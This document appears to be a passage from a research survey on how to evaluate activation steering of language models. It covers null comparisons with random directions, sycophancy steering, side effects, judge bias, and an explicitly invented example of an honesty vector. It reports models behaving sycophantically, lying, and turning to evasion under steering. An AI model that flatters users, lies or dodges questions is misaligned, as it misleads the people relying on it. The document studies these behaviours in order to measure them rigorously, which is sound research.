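Bhalla and colleagues designed an early test that judged success only from the generated text. They chose ten topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, and tried to make four models mention them in response to 210 open-ended prompts. The intervention success rate is the share of responses that contain the topic's word or phrase. A language model rated each response's coherence, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model. The researchers plotted success against coherence to see how much coherence each method lost at a given success rate.

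The probes were 100% accurate on test data for every topic and model, but steering along their weights required much larger edits than the best methods did to reach a reasonable success rate. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any internal method.

The best internal methods in most comparisons were the logit lens and a variant, the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer's activation to score every token in the vocabulary. To steer towards coffee, the researchers raised the score for "coffee" and converted the scores back into an activation. The test counted a response as successful if it contained the word "coffee".

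This design is limited because, at the last layer, raising the word's score makes the word more likely by algebra. That isn't guaranteed at earlier layers, and in GPT2-small the lens methods worked much better in late layers than in early ones. The coherence rating does catch the crudest failures. At high strength, the logit lens made one model write "Yoga" over and over, which counts as a success but gets a low coherence rating. Neither score shows whether the method would work for a concept that isn't a word, such as writing in French, for which the researchers couldn't use the logit lens at all.

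### A null comparison full of near copies

Researchers usually compare a steering vector with a null set of random vectors of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (*SteerCheck*, 2026) examined how much this comparison and two stricter ones can prove. They steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy and tested it on 128 two-option questions. The vector raised the target answer's logit relative to the other answer's by 4.23 on average.

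They did not match the random directions on length, because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Their off-target KL divergence compares the model's next-token predictions with and without steering, averaged over neutral prompts unrelated to sycophancy. For a small push of strength $c$ along a direction $v$, it is roughly

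$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a push in each direction.

Suppose $v^\top F v$ is 4 for a steering vector and 1 for a random vector, both of length 1. At equal strength, the steering vector changes the predictions four times as much by this measure, so it might score higher only because it is more disruptive. Matching the two on $\kappa$ would make the steering vector's strength half the random vector's. Luo and colleagues set the strength of every direction this way, with a target $\kappa$ between 0.09 and 0.11, and never used a direction's effect on sycophancy to choose its strength.

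They compared the vector with 320 directions from each of three families:

- Isotropic directions are completely random.
- PCA directions are random mixtures of the activations' top eight principal components.
- Sign-randomised directions use the same contrast pairs as the real vector, but a coin flip decides whether to reverse each pair's difference before averaging.

| | Isotropic | PCA | Sign-randomised |
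|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the effects | 2.35 | 3.84 | 4.12 |
| Directions that beat the vector's 4.23 | 0 of 320 | 0 of 320 | 4 of 320 |
| Corrected p-value (must be below 0.01) | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Directions with a cosine of at least 0.5 with the vector | 0% | 7.8% | 25.3% |

On its average effect, the vector beat the isotropic and PCA directions but failed against the sign-randomised ones. The four sign-randomised directions that beat it were nearly the same as the vector, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93, so the failure is weak evidence that the vector's effect had little to do with the labels on the pairs. The vector would have passed if two fewer directions had beaten it.

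Flipping signs doesn't remove a concept that all the pairs share. In the extreme case, every pair has the same difference $d$. The average after random flips is then some multiple of $d$, usually a small one because most of the pairs cancel out. But the researchers rescale every direction to the required strength, which turns even a tiny multiple back into a full-sized push along $d$ or $-d$. Luo and colleagues derived an approximation for the general case:

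$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i\,(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i\,\|d_i\|}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, $u$ is the real vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The left side is the standard deviation of the cosines between the sign-randomised directions and the real vector. For this vector, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more pairs doesn't help. Cleaner pairs increase the standard deviation, because their differences align more closely with the vector.

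A null comparison can therefore contain the thing being tested. Luo and colleagues don't consider the p-value invalid. It holds if the sign of each pair is arbitrary under the null hypothesis. But the comparison group includes near copies of the vector, so the vector's failure to beat that group is weak evidence that the concept plays no role.

Raj's results fit this explanation. Vectors from shuffled labels, which are the same as sign-randomised vectors, had almost no effect on average. Large effects in opposite directions probably cancelled out, since a shuffled vector is as likely to point with the real vector as against it. In each of 109 settings, Raj compared the real vector with 20 random vectors and 20 shuffled ones. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the random vectors in 96% of settings, but beat that of the shuffled vectors in only 72.5%.

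Isotropic directions have the opposite weakness, because they are almost perpendicular to the vector and therefore easy to beat. The isotropic directions in *SteerCheck* still raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the vector's effect, so part of that effect may be a response to any disturbance of this size. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect. A vector for a neighbouring concept, such as disagreeing with people in general, could therefore beat the isotropic directions too.

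*Angular Steering* (2025) steers models by rotating activations within a plane, and it includes both kinds of control. Planes made from two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. Planes made from the real direction and one random direction steered most models less strongly, but still had a clear effect on Llama-3.2-3B. Some effect was to be expected, since these planes contained the real direction.

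Researchers who use sign-randomised directions can report each direction's cosine with the real vector without running the model again. They can also reverse exactly half of the pairs, so that whatever the pairs share largely cancels out. For a probe or an SAE, an untrained network may be a more useful null than a random direction.

### Could anything have passed?

Luo and colleagues required a vector to beat all three families on two measures, its average effect and its effect on the questions where steering worked worst. The sycophancy vector failed the second measure against every family. To find out whether any vector could pass, they later tested one that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for reducing toxicity passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen3-14B.

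These positive controls show that the requirements can be met, but they don't perfectly match the sycophancy test. They used sign-randomised directions with exactly half of the signs reversed in each block of 16 pairs, which probably made the comparison easier. None of the three passes held when the analysis allowed for a small departure from the assumption that each pair's sign is arbitrary.

The researchers also built artificial directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the sycophancy score, which is the direction that raises the score fastest. They detected artificial directions with a cosine of 0.20 but not 0.15 under a slightly different rule, which again required beating all three families. The real vector's cosine with the gradient was 0.154, so this rule would probably have missed a genuine effect of that size. Such an effect would have passed a comparison against isotropic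 directions alone.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses a simpler positive control. It measures how steering towards one behaviour changes others, across 67 behaviours, but only for vectors first shown to change their own target behaviour. Without this check, a vector that did nothing would appear to have no side effects.

### When the user is right

A good outcome measure also has to distinguish the intended effect from similar ones. A less sycophantic model should correct users who are wrong and agree with users who are right. Luo and colleagues wrote 64 factual questions in two versions, one with the user wrong and one with the user right, and tested two models with two scoring methods. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, but in three of them it also lowered that score when the user was right.

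The full results suggest that in three of the four cases, steering made the model oppose the user whether or not the user was right. Testing only mistaken users would have made all four look like successes. The contrast pairs may explain the opposition, because in one set that Luo and colleagues used to build vectors, the desired answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes".

The models then answered freely, and three people rated the responses. When the user was wrong, steering raised the share of factually correct answers by 17.2 percentage points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but by only 1.6 points in Qwen3-14B. The DeepSeek result passed the study's tests for mistaken and correct users, but the Qwen result did not.

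An automatic judge, Gemma-3-27B, rated the same responses but failed its calibration test, scoring a macro-F1 of 0.562 when Luo and colleagues had required 0.80. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. People rated 1,141 of the 1,368 responses as factually correct, so a judge that called every response correct would be right 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 over the four truth labels would be about 0.23. The researchers treated the automatic ratings as exploratory and based their main conclusions about free answers on the human ratings.

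### What else changed?

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes three levels of tests for side effects. General tests measure qualities such as fluency or exam scores, and most studies stop there. Stricter tests check behaviors closely related to the target. For instance, a vector that stops a model from refusing harmless requests should not stop it from refusing dangerous ones. The strictest tests repeat those checks under harder conditions, such as adversarial attacks.

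Limiting a model's loss on some exams doesn't limit it on others. Raj chose settings that kept the estimated loss on three exams to three percentage points, then tested them on 64 school mathematics problems that weren't used to choose them. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points, although with so few problems only 14 of the 56 results showed a clear fall.

Side effects can also grow when the prompts change. Yang and colleagues chose steering strengths on English prompts and tested the methods in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With difference-in-means steering in Gemma-2-2B, the target concept appeared about as strongly in the other languages as in English, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 on a two-point scale.

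### Costs, and judges that share the model's mistakes

These steps vary widely in how much work they take. Algebra and cosines between vectors need no new runs of the model, but the sycophancy comparison in *SteerCheck* involved 962 interventions, each positive control involved 2,999, and the three raters gave 4,104 ratings. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, but they can't replace the others. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes searching with probes as taking little compute and searching with interventions as taking a lot. Its probes were informative in two models, but intervening along the direction they suggested had a selective effect in only one.

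Some dependence can remain after all seven steps, especially when an AI judge shares training data with the model it grades. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small student models on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the same three large models to judge the students. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each favoured the student trained on its own answers, with an average bias score of 24% to 28%. The score would be 20% if each judge gave its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gave that student 40%. The bias between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero.

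The same bias could arise in steering research if one model both writes the contrast pairs and grades the steered text. The near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 shows that a shared source doesn't always cause a large bias, so the size of the bias is worth measuring.

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted how often pairs among 18 models failed the same questions, after adjusting for question difficulty. Models that shared more failures with another model also tended to judge its answers too generously, with a correlation of about 0.51. Giving such judges less weight made a panel 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote. This method needs questions with known answers, but whether a reply is evasive or sycophantic is often a matter of judgement, so human ratings of a sample are still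 the best check.

### An invented result, step by step

Consider again the researcher who wants a model to lie less. All the numbers in this example are made up. She builds a vector from 200 contrast pairs, adds it at strength 20 to activations of length 50, and reports three results:

- The cosine between the activations and the vector rises from 0 to 0.37.
- A probe trained on the same pairs used to give a typical activation a 10% chance of being honest, and now gives it 86%.
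- The model picks the honest option in 74% of 400 held-out two-option questions, up from 55%.

She concludes that the vector makes the model more honest.

A researcher who claims that a model is "more honest" first has to define the term. A model under pressure can lie, say what it believes, or avoid the question, so it can lie less without saying what it believes more often.

Next, she works out what her scores would be if both claims were false. The cosine and the probe's reading follow from the algebra of adding the vector, so she reports them as manipulation checks. The two-option result could have contradicted her claims, so she keeps it as evidence for now.

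She then notices that option A was the honest one in all her contrast pairs and test questions. After she shuffles the letters, the rate of honest choices rises only from 55% to 63%, so the letter A accounted for 11 points of the original 19-point gain.

To measure the outcome independently, the researcher writes 400 new prompts that pressure the model to lie and lets it answer freely. A judge model from another family grades the answers without labels showing which came from the steered model, and its grades agree well with human grades on a sample. As a positive control, she also tests the unsteered model with an instruction to be honest.

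| Free answers | Unsteered | Steered | Instruction to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 40% | 31% | 22% |
| Says what it believes | 35% | 37% | 58% |
| Avoids the question | 25% | 32% | 20% |

The margin of error on each change is about seven points. Lies fell by nine points, which supports the claim that the model lies less. The rise in how often it says what it believes was only two points, too small to support the claim that it does so more often. The test could detect an increase, since the instruction produced one of 23 points.

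She then compares the vector with 200 random directions matched on off-target KL divergence. They reduce lies by two points on average, and none matches the vector's nine-point reduction (p = 1/201, or 0.005), so the effect depends on the direction. She also tests 200 sign-randomised directions, and 12 do at least as well as the vector (p = 0.065). All 12 have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the vector, so she doesn't count this as a refutation.

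The table suggests a rival explanation, that the vector makes the model less willing to commit itself. She builds a second vector from pairs that differ in evasiveness but not in honesty. It has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the first and reduces lies by eight points, so she can no longer be confident that the original is an honesty vector.

Finally, she measures side effects. Exam accuracy hardly changes, but the model now avoids 11% of ordinary, harmless questions, up from 4%. She can still report that steering reduced lies by about nine points on prompts like these, but she also has to report that the model mostly replaced those lies with evasion, and that telling it to be honest worked better.
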